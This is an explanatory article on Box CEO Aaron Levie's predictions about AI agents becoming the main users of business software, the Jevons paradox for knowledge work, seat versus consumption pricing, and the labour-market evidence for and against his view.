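# Aaron Levie on AI agents, business software and office work

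## Who Aaron Levie is and what Levie predicts

Aaron Levie is the co-founder and chief executive of Box, a company that stores documents for other companies and controls who may open them. Since 2024 Levie has argued in many interviews that AI agents will do a growing share of office work and become the main users of business software. Agents are AI models that carry a task through many steps instead of answering one question at a time. Levie expects them to lead to more software and more work, while many investors fear that agents will shrink the software industry and many workers fear for their jobs.

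Levie attended the University of Southern California from 2003 to 2005, according to the speaker biography in Cisco's *Content & AI*, and left to found Box. In McKinsey's *Start up & scale up*, Levie recalls that the founders were in their second year of college and wanted to make files easy to reach from anywhere. Money from the investor Mark Cuban led them to drop out. Since 2007 they have sold only to businesses. Levie's co-founder, Dylan Smith, is Box's chief financial officer.

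Customers keep contracts, financial documents, marketing material and research data in Box. In an early 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Aaron Levie, CEO of Box, on Box AI*, Levie said Box had about 115,000 customer companies and well over 100 billion files. By June 2026 its customers included 68% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, according to CXOTalk's *Box CEO Aaron Levie*. Still, Box is a mid-sized software company and is not growing fast. Wheatley (2026), in *Momentum in agentic AI powers Box to a comfortable earnings and revenue beat*, reported quarterly revenue of $333 million, up 11% from a year earlier.

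Box does not train its own large AI models. Its product Box AI connects other companies' models to a customer's documents and keeps the customer's existing permissions in force. According to TBPN Digest's *Aaron Levie on enterprise AI* (2025), an automated digest of an interview, Levie took six and a half minutes to decide against training models, given the hundreds of billions of dollars that AI laboratories were spending on computing. Levie gave the journalist Oreskovic (2024) a second reason in *Box CEO Aaron Levie remembers the moment he realized ChatGPT was a game changer*, saying that many suppliers would compete to cut prices, so Box should not rely too heavily on one. Customers can now build agents on both Claude and ChatGPT models, according to CMC Markets' *The Power of Data*.

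Box earns more if companies run many agents from rival suppliers over documents stored somewhere neutral, and Levie predicts something close to that. Fortt Knox's *A Counter-Narrative in the Software Rout*, an AI-assisted newsletter summary from February 2026, describes software chiefs who, interviewed while their shares were falling, accepted that AI was disruptive but placed their own companies in a protected category. Levie fits this pattern. His argument may still be right, but its figures on what customers want come from him, and he sells to those customers.

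### One contract, from software to agents

When a company receives a contract from a new supplier, someone has to read it, check its clauses and route it to the person who can approve it. The lawyer who does this probably works in *software as a service* (SaaS), which the vendor runs and the lawyer uses over the internet, usually by subscription. The company pays by the *seat*, one named person's right to use the product, so ten lawyers need ten seats. The signed contract belongs in a *system of record*, the software that holds the company's authoritative data on a subject. If two copies show different renewal dates, the one in the system of record counts.

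An *AI agent* is an AI model that works through a task in repeated steps, using tools and data, with some freedom to choose the next step. Older automation lacks that freedom and follows fixed rules, such as one that sends every invoice above a certain amount to the finance director. An agent can read an odd liability clause in a contract, look up how the company handled a similar one and decide that the contract needs a specialist.

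Levie describes the history of AI in offices as a move from models to assistants to agents. The fullest early version is in Qualified's *Rise of the AI Workforce*, from the AI Workforce Summit of July 2024. In his account, AI models spent about a decade doing single, narrow tasks, such as labelling an image or completing a sentence. ChatGPT then turned the model into an assistant people could talk to. Agents came when developers stopped querying the model like a database and began using it as a reasoning engine, giving it information and tools.

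Earlier AI models could classify a file as a contract, but only after training for that kind of document. In *The best argument I’ve heard for why AI won't take your job*, a May 2026 interview with Platformer, Levie recalled that the technology never took off at Box because legal documents and financial research each needed a separate model. An assistant can answer a question about a contract's renewal date, but the lawyer must still think of the question and act on the answer. In an example Levie gave The Cognitive Revolution, an agent reviews the contract, pulls out the riskiest clauses and routes the contract to the right person.

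An AI assistant can get even a simple question wrong when a company has several versions of a document, which explains much of Levie's interest in where documents are kept. There may be a final version, a first draft and the same draft with a colleague's edits. Search software that matches by meaning finds all of them relevant, and nothing in the text shows which one is authoritative. Company files also lack the links and reputation that help rank a news site above a stranger's blog on the public web. Box's Hubs feature lets employees gather the authoritative copies on one topic and get answers drawn only from those. Levie admits that Box was lucky, because it had begun building Hubs for other reasons about a year before ChatGPT. He says Hubs works at least 100 times better than searching everything, but no published test supports that figure.

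### Three eras of business software

Levie also divides the history of software into three eras. Systems of record came first, about 40 years ago. These include the databases in which companies track customers, orders and accounts, and they are deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same result. Next came systems of engagement, such as Slack and Box itself, where people share files, talk and decide how the work proceeds. Levie calls the third era "systems of intelligence", in which AI automates the loose, changeable work that people did themselves in the second.

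For the supplier's contract, the first era provided a database row with the renewal date, and the second provided a shared draft with everyone's comments. In the third, an agent reads the draft, proposes changes and updates the row. Levie's case for the size of this third market rests on one premise, that "the vast majority of work is actually not deterministic" and so older software couldn't handle it. He offers no measurement of this, though anyone who has watched a contract go round an office will find it plausible.

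Levie also claims, too generously, that the new systems will have all the benefits of structure and all the flexibility of human collaboration. A system that adapts its answer to circumstances can also give different answers to the same question, and Levie says in the same interview that a business process that works 98% of the time is unacceptable in a regulated industry. Levie is more careful in later interviews, telling Platformer that a company running a global supply chain still wants deterministic software underneath, but that who or what operates it changes. On that reading, each new era adds a layer on top of the earlier ones, and the oldest stays in place.

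### The three claims

Levie's thesis is easier to test as three separate claims, because any of them could fail without the others.

Levie's first prediction is that agents will mostly do work that companies now leave undone. In July 2024 he estimated that 95% of the uses for AI that customers brought to Box involved work their employees were not doing. A company will not assign someone on a six-figure salary to reread every old contract for one clause, but it might spend $50 on computing to have it done. In early 2025 Levie added that new uses are easier to sell because they don't disturb anyone. A vendor who offers to do an existing job 40% more cheaply has to get past approval committees, a six-month trial and a manager with 17 other projects.

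The mechanism is sensible, but the 95% figure is weak because it is one executive's impression of the requests that reach a document-storage company, and people naturally bring such a company their neglected documents. In AIM Research's *Aaron Levie Is Betting on Agents, Not Models*, from May 2025, Levie uses the same figure differently, saying that people have wishes for 95% of their data that they never act on. The figure is best read as "nearly all". A customer's first request also doesn't show what the customer will do later, once the agent works and the budget is tight. Levie's argument that the result is more employment needs further steps.

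The second claim is that agents will use business software far more than people do. Levie told Platformer that people account for perhaps 90% of the activity on such software today, and that agents will account for that share in about three years. Levie expects companies to keep their workers and add agents, though agents could also reach that share if most of the workers were gone.

Levie's third claim is that companies will take years to adapt. In early 2025 Levie called this "at a minimum a decade-long change", but in the same conversation thought that something people would once have called artificial general intelligence, AI able to do almost any mental task, could arrive within a few years. Levie expects companies to take longer because they have to sort out their data, permissions and staff, and because they need very high reliability.

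The second claim's three-year timeline is compatible with the third's ten-year one because the second is about agents' share of activity and the third is about how companies are organised. One agent can open more files in an hour than an employee does in a month, so a few enthusiastic companies could give agents a high share of activity long before most companies have reorganised. A high share of agent traffic, if it comes, will therefore be poor evidence that offices have changed.

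### The record from 2023 to 2026

Levie has made these claims often enough to allow a dated comparison.

- Second half of 2023: this is when Levie began to notice software that does the work itself, by the recollection given to Qualified in July 2024.
- 1 April 2024: Oreskovic published Levie's admission that, three months before ChatGPT, Box used language models only for basic text classification and a security task.
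- 21 May 2024: agents were Levie's candidate for the next big breakthrough in AI, according to the programme notes of 20VC's *Box's Aaron Levie on Predictions for the Next Wave of AI* (2024).
- July 2024: Levie told the AI Workforce Summit that agents were on "day one" and guessed that there would be a hundred times more of them in three years.
- Early 2025: Levie set out the three eras of software and the decade of change on The Cognitive Revolution.
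- 31 March 2025: Levie argued that AI enlarges the market for business software, as TBPN Digest summarises it.
- 25 August 2025: Levie, Casado and colleagues (2025), in *Aaron Levie and Steven Sinofsky on the AI-Worker Future*, compared rival definitions of an agent, from a background task to an autonomous intern.
- Also in 2025: Levie still called it "day one" for agents in companies, in GeekWire's *Box CEO Aaron Levie on AI agents, enterprise data, and the future of work*.
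- Also in 2025: AI would entrench the established software companies, Levie told the publication The Information, where McLaughlin and Holmes, in *Box CEO Says AI Will Entrench Old-Guard Enterprise Apps, Not Hurt Them*, reported it.
- February 2026: Levie repeated that view to Fortt Knox during a sharp fall in software shares.
- 8 April 2026: the subject had become what happens to software when agents are its primary users, in a16z's *The Agent Era* (2026), a venture capital firm's podcast.
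- May 2026: Levie gave Platformer the forecast that agents would account for 90% of activity.
- June 2026: Levie told CXOTalk that agents had taken off in programming and that the rest of office work would need "years and years".
- 7 June 2026: Box expected to pass 3,000 employees and had created 13 new job categories because of AI, in The News International's *Box CEO says AI is driving hiring, not layoffs* (2026).
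- 1 December 2026: "Agents are everywhere," Levie told Wheatley, with insurance-style claims processing and the protection of company documents among the examples.

Levie had made all three claims in some form by early 2025 and has dropped none of them. The July 2024 forecast is the most open to being proved wrong, because it has a deadline of mid-2027. It is also easy to meet, because Levie said at the time that very few agents were working at any scale, so a hundredfold increase could still be modest. Levie made two firmer guesses on the same occasion, that an agent that answered 5% of customers' questions wrongly would get only about 0.1% wrong in three years, and that a task costing $2 would cost about 10 cents.

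The meaning of "agent" has narrowed. In early 2025 Box applied the word to almost everything it offered, including a chat with a single document, partly to spare customers a long list of product types. By May 2026 Levie used it to mean a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools and can work for a minute or a month while a person steers it or reviews its work. He thought this design might be the final form of the technology.

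Levie's view of Box's role has also changed. In the early interviews, he mostly described agents that customers would set up inside Box and link to other products. In 2026 he assumed that many agents would run in the AI laboratories' own products and use Box only for documents. Over the same period, he became more selective in defending established software companies. In early 2025 he grouped Box with Salesforce and ServiceNow as companies with a great opportunity. In May 2026 he expected winners and losers among software companies but declined to name the losers, and in December he told Wheatley that Box is "much more of a platform" and does not face the same challenges as traditional SaaS.

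## Why Levie expects AI to create more work for people

Levie argues that AI will create more work for people because companies will put their gains into growth, as their rivals would, people will have to finish what agents start, and customers will ask for more once they see what AI can do. His argument needs these reasons because agents could do a great deal of neglected work without creating any jobs. For example, a company could spend $50 on computing to reread its old contracts without hiring anyone.

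### From neglected work to new hires

Levie gave Platformer an example from his own week. Before a business trip, he had an agent list the 50 largest companies in the region and find their heads of IT, which took 15 to 30 minutes, including some corrections. AI had made the job easy to start, and starting it created more work for him. He then spent two hours writing to those people, and wondered whether the task deserved a full-time employee with an agent.

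Levie's example for a whole company is a sales team. Speaking to Qualified in July 2024, he supposed that a dollar of sales salary brings in $2 and that AI raises this to $2.50. He expects most companies to respond by spending more on sales until the return on an extra dollar falls back to its old level, rather than holding spending steady and keeping the extra money. If AI also finds more potential customers per dollar, the company needs more salespeople to talk to them. He similarly reasons that if engineers produce 20% more code per dollar, the company will build more features, earn more revenue and increase its engineering budget.

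Levie argues that a company that takes the gain from AI as profit loses ground to a competitor that uses it to grow. He attaches "an asterisk" because the claim is about the economy as a whole, and individual firms will choose differently. According to Every's *CEO Aaron Levie says AI agents expand work instead of eliminating it*, he said that if AI let Box's lawyers review contracts twice as fast, he would keep them all. Box would answer customers sooner and probably sell more, which could lead to more hiring.

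The sales example explains why a company would spend more, but not why it would spend the money on people, and Levie accepts that some of it will go to more AI. The example also applies better to one company than to a whole industry. Faster lawyers may win Box a deal that a rival would otherwise have won, but once the rival has the same tools, the customer still needs only one place to store its documents. Competition does lower prices, though, so the argument depends on how much more customers buy when work gets cheaper.

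### The Jevons essay

The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would raise England's coal consumption, because people would find so many new uses for cheaper steam power. The *Jevons paradox* is the idea that using a resource more efficiently can raise total use of it. Levie applied it to knowledge work, meaning paid work done mainly with information, in his essay *Jevons Paradox for Knowledge Work*, which he published on 26 December 2025, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

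Levie thinks the main effect of AI is to reduce the investment a project needs, and that people who calculate a return on investment focus too much on the return. A ten-person services firm that wanted its own software once needed several people to write and maintain it, so the project never began. Now one employee can build a prototype in a few days. He expects demand to rise "10X or 100X" in many areas of work, and he expects most AI use to go to projects that nobody would otherwise have started.

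Most of the essay's historical examples are about computers and software. Mainframe computers numbered in the hundreds, the smaller minicomputers in the tens of thousands and personal computers in the millions. Accounting software spread from the largest corporations to small businesses such as barbershops. These examples are good reasons to expect people to use far more AI as it gets cheaper, but they are poor evidence about jobs, because they show growing use of computing rather than growing demand for workers. Levie needs a case in which technology made people more productive and employers then wanted more of them.

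Levie gives marketing as an example. By his figures, a few hundred thousand Americans worked in marketing, advertising and related jobs in the 1970s and a few million do today. He attributes the growth to better tools, which let small businesses advertise. He calls the figures "back of the envelope math (from AI of course)". They are loose enough to fit a fourfold or a tenfold rise, and the whole American workforce also grew by well over half in that time. Some real increase is plausible, but the multiple deserves no weight, and one occupation picked because it grew can't show how often better tools create jobs.

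Higher productivity did not create more work in farming. As PPC Land points out, farm productivity rose and food got cheaper, but people did not eat much more, and agriculture's share of American employment fell from 40% in 1900 to under 2% in 2024.

### When cheaper work means more hours

Marketing and farming differ in their price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose AI divides both the price of a task and the human hours it takes by k. If e is constant, customers buy k^e times as many tasks, so total human hours are multiplied by k^(e−1).

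For example, a law firm that reviews 100 contracts a month at five hours each needs 500 hours. If AI cuts the review to one hour and the price to a fifth, k is 5. If e is 1.5, clients send about 1,118 contracts a month, which take 1,118 hours, about 2.2 times the original total. If e is 0.5, clients send about 224 contracts, and hours fall to about 45% of the original total. If e is exactly 1, hours don't change.

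The writer Cal Newport uses the same factor of five in *The Dark Side of the Jevons Paradox*. If one programmer can do the work of five, companies might dismiss 80% of their programmers, or software might become so cheap that many more organisations pay for their own. A larger k makes both outcomes more extreme. In November 2026 Levie said teams that redesign their work around AI could produce up to ten times as much, according to IBTimes UK's *Box CEO Aaron Levie Warns AI Could Create 10X Productivity Gap* (2026). With k at 10, hours would rise to about 3.2 times their original level or fall to about 0.32 times that level.

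Levie gives no estimate of e, which must vary a lot between tasks. A company may want every old contract reviewed once review is cheap, but it will still file only the tax returns that the law requires. *The Jevons Paradox for Intelligence*, a 2026 essay, quotes two writers who disagree about the typical case. David Oks thinks demand for most of what people produce is more elastic than we recognise. Clay Wren accepts this for software but thinks tax preparation, legal document review and freelance video editing are bounded markets, where higher productivity mostly means fewer workers.

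The essay sides with Oks and points to the law firm A&O Shearman, whose AI tool for drafting contracts is used by hundreds of firms. That is evidence of demand for cheap drafting, but it doesn't answer Wren's question about how many hours of lawyers' time that demand requires. PPC Land reports a more useful figure from research on marketing agencies, which want each account manager to handle 64 clients instead of 35. An agency that achieves this needs 83% more clients just to keep its current staff busy.

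Levie has a good reply in cases where nobody was doing the work before. The formula multiplies existing hours, so it leaves out work that starts from zero. Box has hired people to market to particular industries, which used to take more staff than it could afford. "Now, you're hiring one or two to do the work of 10," Levie said in The Star's *How 1 tech company created 13 new types of jobs* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. Those one or two jobs are new at Box, but a competitor that already employed ten people for this work could cut eight.

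### The last mile

In the formula, human hours per task fall only as fast as the price, but they could fall much faster. If the price falls by a factor k and human hours per task by a larger factor m, total hours change by k^e/m. With k at 5, e at 1.5 and m at 50, customers buy about 11 times as many tasks, but people work only about 22% of the hours they did before. If agents need no human hours at all, AI use can keep growing while employment in that work falls to zero. Oks acknowledges that the argument holds "as long as humans are complementary to the production process".

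Levie thinks people will remain complementary to AI because of the *last mile*, his term for the checking, judgement and follow-up that turn an AI's output into finished work. He told Platformer that AI does the first 80% of a professional's job and that the value lies in the other 20%. For example, an accountant asks for the three documents a client forgot, and an engineer keeps the software running and gets up at night when there is a security breach. Levie says people see this work in their own jobs but assume that AI will soon eliminate someone else's. He also mentions a newspaper report of lawyers swamped by clients who want AI-generated advice checked, an example of AI drafts creating paid work.

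Levie also expects the last mile to grow. AI might automate 90% of a job, then another 9%, then another 0.9%, but he expects customers to keep asking for more until the original 90% is "the new 50%". Taken literally, this makes the job 1.8 times its old size and leaves people with 0.9 times their old workload. In the same conversation, Levie says the demands on an engineer go up tenfold. If AI does 90% of that larger job, the amount of human work stays the same. His examples therefore support roughly stable employment better than they support growth. Once AI does 99% of a job, demand has to rise a hundredfold to keep the amount of human work the same.

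The last mile fairly describes office work with the AI of 2025 and 2026. Levie observes in his essay that nothing was then close to fully autonomous, but he gives no reason why checking and follow-up should stay beyond AI. People may keep legal responsibility for longer. Levie told the newsletter Forward Future that a person will answer for an agent's mistakes for the foreseeable future. But one person can answer for the work of many agents.

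The work that remains may also be dull. Casey Newton, who interviewed Levie for Platformer, worried that reviewing AI output would be "pure drudgery". Levie conceded that some programmers are already burning out on it, but he thought programming was unusual. He expected that a banker who spends 15 hours moving images around a pitch deck would be glad to stop. Newport is less sure that more work is always welcome. Email made communication easier, and the average knowledge worker is now interrupted every two minutes. Newport still hopes the paradox holds, because otherwise there would be fewer jobs.

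### Supporters and rival forecasts

Newton called Levie's case the best argument he had heard for why AI won't take people's jobs. Addy Osmani endorsed Levie's essay three days after it appeared, in *The Efficiency Paradox* (2025), and thought the burden of proof should now fall on those who expect less demand for people. However, Osmani's examples are about output rather than employment. In one, a startup that could maintain one product now maintains four with the same three people. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, made a similar argument about employment in April 2026 and named it the "Jevons employment effect" (Fortune, 2026).

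In May 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, made the best-known opposing forecast, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. When Forward Future asked Levie whether half of all white-collar jobs would disappear in five years, he replied that people's job is to make AI agents productive. Later in the interview, he brought up the Jevons paradox and said that a small business that used to need ten people might soon need 50. Anthropic has since outlined three levels of disruption to the American job market. In *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, Jassem (2026) reported that the loss could come within four years.

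Levie forecasts that there will be more software engineers in 2029 than in 2026. He expects technology companies to let some engineers go, and drug makers, banks and manufacturers to hire them. A project that once took 30 to 50 engineers might now take 5 or 10, so companies that could never outbid Google for talent could take it on.

### What has happened to jobs

Box had 2,900 employees at the start of 2026 and expects more than 3,000 by early 2027, according to The Star. Its 13 new kinds of job include "forward deployed engineers", who help customers set up AI, and automation engineers, who do the same for colleagues. Levie says Box hires because it sells AI and because it uses AI, and only the second reason applies to most employers. Stephan Meier, who teaches business strategy at Columbia University, thinks it is unclear whether such jobs will last. Levie expects them to, though he says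 hiring might level off when AI slows down.

Box is hiring more slowly than the list of job titles might suggest. Going from 2,900 to 3,000 employees is an increase of 3.4%, while its workforce grew by about 6% a year from 2019 to 2022, mostly before ChatGPT was released. Box shows that a company can use AI heavily and still add staff, but not that AI caused the growth. Its revenue is growing at 11%, and software companies with rising sales usually hire.

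The national figures are less favorable to Levie's view. A November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–2019 trend would predict, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). RAISE US is a nonprofit with more than $500 million for helping workers adapt to AI, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). The 1.5 million figure assumes that the old trend would have continued, but actual white-collar employment has also fallen, by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

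The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The timing also suggests that agents aren't the whole explanation, since the fall began in spring 2023 and Levie said in July 2024 that hardly any agents were working at scale. Job advertisements provide better evidence. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while across the broader economy it barely changed. Interest rates alone don't easily explain that difference, though the industries that adopted AI fastest may also have over-hired the most.

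*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found a similar pattern among new graduates. Those with the most AI-exposed degrees had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Most of the missing workers in the Burning Glass report had also never been hired. Levie's promise to keep all his lawyers doesn't address this drop in hiring, because a company can keep its current lawyers without hiring new ones.

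Other evidence shows little change in the number of jobs. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of how people used Anthropic's AI, Claude. In heavily exposed occupations, real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The lowest earners lost the most, and there was no significant effect on top earners. The fall in wage growth fits poorly with Slok's own "Jevons employment effect", because growing demand for workers should push wages up.

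A survey of 12,000 European firms, cited in *The Jevons Paradox for Intelligence*, found that AI raised productivity by 4% without reducing staff. This is reassuring about the present but barely tests Levie's theory, because with k at only 1.04, the formula gives a change in hours of about 2% in either direction, which is easy to miss. More recently, professional and business services accounted for about 70,000 of the 165,000 jobs the US added in October 2026, according to Marketplace's *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround* (2026). This could be the start of the recovery Levie expects, but one month's gain could also be noise.

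Call centres are a harder test of Levie's view, because a chatbot can sometimes handle a customer's whole request. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, from October 2026, reports that worldwide headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year on year in each of the latest eight quarters, and in no other quarter since 2009. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment followed the same trend as other office employment until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or fell while other office employment kept growing. A general slowdown would not produce that difference, but the difference doesn't prove that AI caused the decline, because other changes in customer service could have happened at the same time.

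The decline is uneven. Rogelberg reported in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that overseas call-centre employment was still growing fast. Both findings can be true if work is moving to cheaper countries while the worldwide total shrinks. However, Revelio Labs also finds weakness in the middle-income countries that would be expected to gain from that shift.

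Wren had warned about a case like this, where total activity grows but some workers lose badly, as American factory workers did when manufacturing moved to China. Revelio Labs found that only 10.8% of the former call-centre workers in middle-income countries who found other jobs moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

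## Agents as the main users of business software

Most software companies charge by the seat, so they lose revenue when customers cut staff. Levie argues that agents will use the same software far more than people ever did, and that vendors can charge for that use. He has given figures for this several times, but they measure different things.

| Date | Forecast | What Levie compares |
|---|---|---|
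| July 2024 | 100 times more within three years | Agents in 2027 with agents in 2024 |
| October 2025 | 100 to 1,000 times more | Agents with people |
| May 2026 | 10 times as many | Agents with people |
| May 2026 | 90% within about three years | Agents' activity with all activity on business software |
| June 2026 | 100 times more | Agents' use of software with people's use |

Sarah Perez reported the October 2025 forecast for TechCrunch on 29 October, and Levie gave both May figures to Platformer.

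Between October 2025 and May 2026, Levie's forecast fell from at least 100 agents per person to 10. The drop may not mean he lowered his expectations, because nobody has settled how to count agents. If an agent starts 50 short-lived helpers to read 50 contracts, that could count as one agent or 51. The forecasts of activity also differ. If agents account for 90% of activity, they take nine actions for every human one, but if they use software 100 times more than people do, their share is about 99%. Levie also told Platformer that an agent can work at 100 times a person's scale. Ten such agents per person would do 1,000 times as much as people, a share of 99.9%.

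The 90% forecast is the easiest to check, because a vendor can count actions in its own logs. The other forecasts are best read as "a lot more". More activity doesn't mean proportionally more finished work. In *How SaaS can survive the AI revolution*, a Pioneers of AI podcast interview, Levie expected a thousandfold increase in the users of systems of record, but supposed that a law firm with agents might do two to five times as much work. Most of the extra users' actions would be small steps, such as opening a file or looking up a date, and a law firm won't pay for each one as if a lawyer had done it.

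### One insurance claim

Levie doesn't expect agents to replace the software they use. In his design, deterministic software keeps the records and applies the rules, while agents work on top of it, reading, comparing and drafting. He calls software "headless" when agents and other programs use it directly, without the screens designed for people.

One of Levie's examples is an insurer that wants to automate its claims processing. Suppose a pipe bursts and a homeowner submits a $4,200 repair claim with a form, some photographs and a plumber's invoice. The insurer stores these in Box, and an agent extracts the policy number, date and amount. The invoice covers two rooms but the photographs show only one, so the agent asks the homeowner for another photograph.

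The agent then passes the details to the insurer's core claims system, which follows fixed rules. The system confirms that the policy was in force and subtracts a $500 deductible. Because the claim exceeds the limit for automatic payment, the system sends it to a human adjuster, who reads the agent's summary and approves $3,700. The core system pays the homeowner and records the payment, and Box keeps the documents for as long as the insurer's retention rules require.

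If the agent worked out the payment itself, two identical claims could get different amounts, and the insurer would have trouble explaining why. But the fixed rules can't compare a photograph with an invoice. The division of work is sensible, and at least one insurer is buying something like it. On its August earnings call, Box (2026) described an insurer that is connecting Box to its core systems, including Guidewire's insurance software, and has bought extra AI capacity for its mail room and policy processing.

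To handle the homeowner's claim, the insurer might build the agent on a model from Anthropic or OpenAI, which would charge for running the model. Box and the core system's vendor would each charge for their part. The adjuster opens one summary instead of a folder of documents. If that lets the insurer employ fewer adjusters, Box and the core system's vendor will sell fewer seats even as agents use their software more.

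### The same 90% in different futures

Levie's 90% forecast is compatible with that outcome. If people now take 90 of every 100 actions on a piece of software and agents take 10, agents can reach a 90% share in several ways.

| | People's actions | Agents' actions | Total | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| People do as much as before | 90 | 810 | 900 | 90% |
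| People do half as much | 45 | 405 | 450 | 90% |
| Total activity stays the same | 10 | 90 | 100 | 90% |

Levie expects something close to the second row and calls the choice between growth and replacement "the open debate for the industry". Agents' share of traffic can't settle that debate alone. If a vendor announces in 2029 that agents account for 90% of its traffic, that would confirm Levie's forecast but wouldn't show whether the vendor's customers still need their seats.

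Even a count of people's actions wouldn't be enough, because customers buy a seat for each person, however much that person uses the software. In the last row, people's activity falls by 89%. That could mean 89% of the employees have gone, or that everyone still has a job but opens the software once a day instead of nine times. In the second case, the customer might keep every seat, though it would have a good argument for a discount.

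### From seats to seats plus usage

In 2025 Levie thought per-seat pricing no longer worked. That fits a forecast of at least 100 agents per person, since charging per person would leave out almost all of the use. The usual alternative is *consumption pricing*, which charges for the amount of use, such as the number of documents processed or the computing used. Early that year, the host of The Cognitive Revolution was already treating the move from seats to consumption as a key question for software companies.

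By May 2026 Levie was defending per-seat pricing. In Computerworld's *Box CEO embraces shift to ‘headless’ software in the agentic AI era* (2026), he expected seats to be "quite durable", with consumption pricing added for agents that work without a person. He described the same "stacking" of the two pricing models to Platformer. He argues that an agent usually acts for a particular employee, whose seat records which data the employee, and therefore the agent, may open.

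The new position suits Box, since investors were worried about lost seats and Box was still selling more of them. It is also practical. Charging by seat gives the customer a predictable bill, but if each seat included unlimited agent use, a company could run all its agents through a few employees' accounts. Levie told Pioneers of AI that a customer might pay $10, $20 or $30 a month for each person, with some agent use included and a charge for anything beyond it. Agent use can vary widely, since one company may want an agent to review 10 million documents and another may want it to review 50 a week.

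In a hypothetical example, a customer with 1,000 seats at $30 a month each gives up 40% of them, and the vendor loses $12,000 a month. If the vendor charges one cent for each agent action, it needs 1.2 million actions a month to recover that revenue.

That is 2,000 actions for each of the 600 remaining employees, or about 95 per working day. With ten agents per employee, each agent would need to take only about ten a day. Levie's forecasts imply far more use, so the number of actions is unlikely to be the problem.

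The price per action is less certain. At a tenth of a cent, the vendor would need 12 million actions, and it would also have to pay for the computing behind them. If the vendor keeps 81% of its seat revenue after direct costs but only 50% of its agent revenue, it needs about 1.9 million actions at one cent to earn the same gross profit. A customer can also cut its bill by having agents fetch files less often, which is easier than cutting staff. Levie acknowledged on the August call that customers become more sensitive to price as their agents use more computing.

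Consumption pricing makes budgeting harder too. Levie told Computerworld that companies faced a similar problem with cloud computing, but a central team usually controlled that spending. With AI, any employee can start an expensive job. Some vendors instead charge by outcome, such as each customer complaint resolved. Box's closest equivalent is charging by the page to extract data from documents, but Levie expects its pricing to follow the amount of computing used.

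### The case against software companies

Investors sold software shares heavily in early 2026, in what people in the industry called the "SaaSpocalypse". Wheatley describes two fears behind the sell-off, that workers might tell an agent what they want and stop using the software themselves, or that agents might build replacements for it. In the Platformer interview, Casey Newton asked Levie about a third fear, that every software company would become a mere feature and only the AI laboratories would matter.

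Levie is skeptical that customers will build their own systems. He told Platformer that he had not approved any project at Box to replace a purchased product with software written by AI. His main reason is that the time would be better spent on something new. According to TBPN Digest's *Aaron Levie on why AI is 'total upside' for SaaS* (2026), he is "100% bullish" on writing software by describing it to an AI and expects 100 times more software, but wouldn't build Box's own customer-tracking system that way.

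This reply depends on programming time staying scarce. But Levie's Jevons argument assumes that AI will make software projects much cheaper, which would let a company afford more of them, including replacements for the software it now rents. His point about maintenance is stronger. If every company wrote its own payroll and sales systems, each would have to find and fix its own security holes, whereas a vendor can fix them once for all its customers. Companies may therefore build small tools themselves and keep renting the systems that must not fail.

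Levie is more sympathetic to the argument that agents will take over some of what software does. He accepts that a customer in that position might pay less at its next renewal. He thinks other products will gain from agents and that the customer will spend the savings there. He gave Platformer a list of questions for judging which products will last:

- Does the product contain rules or workflows that an agent will still need?
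- Is it the natural place to store the data?
- Does it hold specialist knowledge that the next AI model won't simply learn?
- Do security, governance and trust matter a lot?
- Does it become more useful as more people join, as Slack does?
- Do many different agents need its data?

Levie expects companies to keep their data outside the AI laboratories because a company that uses agents from three suppliers doesn't want three copies of every contract. He points to the growth of Databricks and Snowflake, which manage data for other programs to use. Newton suggested that a to-do list app for teams was a business to get out of, and Levie replied that it was "actively pivoting".

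Box profits if Levie is right, and his list fits Box very well. The list is reasonable, but a product can meet several of the conditions and still lose. On the August call, Levie described a federal agency that quadrupled its Box seats while replacing its old software for managing contracts and collaboration. Contract software stores data and contains workflows, and government contracts need security, but the agency still replaced it. Box counted the replacement of "multiple SaaS vendors" as a success.

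Levie's reply also leaves open who would get the new money. He told Pioneers of AI that AI could make the software market three to five times larger, perhaps ten, by drawing on companies' spending on labour. Companies spend a couple of hundred billion dollars a year on business software and tens of trillions on people. He would happily spend the equivalent of 5% of an engineer's salary on AI. For an engineer paid $200,000, that is $10,000 a year, compared with $360 for a software seat at $30 a month. Much of the $10,000 would go to whoever supplies the AI.

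Levie has also supposed that spending on AI computing could rise from 1% of a company's costs to 10% in three years. He estimates that companies spend about 2% to 4% of revenue on all their IT. If both figures are roughly right, the AI bill would be larger than today's whole IT budget, and finance directors would scrutinise every other software contract. The software market could grow as much as Levie expects while many existing vendors shrink. Levie favours start-ups in fields where no software existed before, such as reviewing contracts.

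By late May the panic had eased and software shares had partly recovered. According to the software business site SaaStr, Box's shares had risen about 36% from their April low by late August, valuing the company at about 3.5 times its expected annual revenue. The recovery shows that investors became less afraid, but it is weak evidence about what customers will do with their seats.

### What Box and other vendors report

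Box now charges in both of the ways Levie describes. Customers buy seats, and they also buy "AI units" for heavier AI use and pay by volume for other programs' access. Box puts many of its AI features, including its controls on outside agents, in its Enterprise Advanced plan, which costs 20% to 40% more than the plan below it. Box therefore also earns money from agents through higher seat prices.

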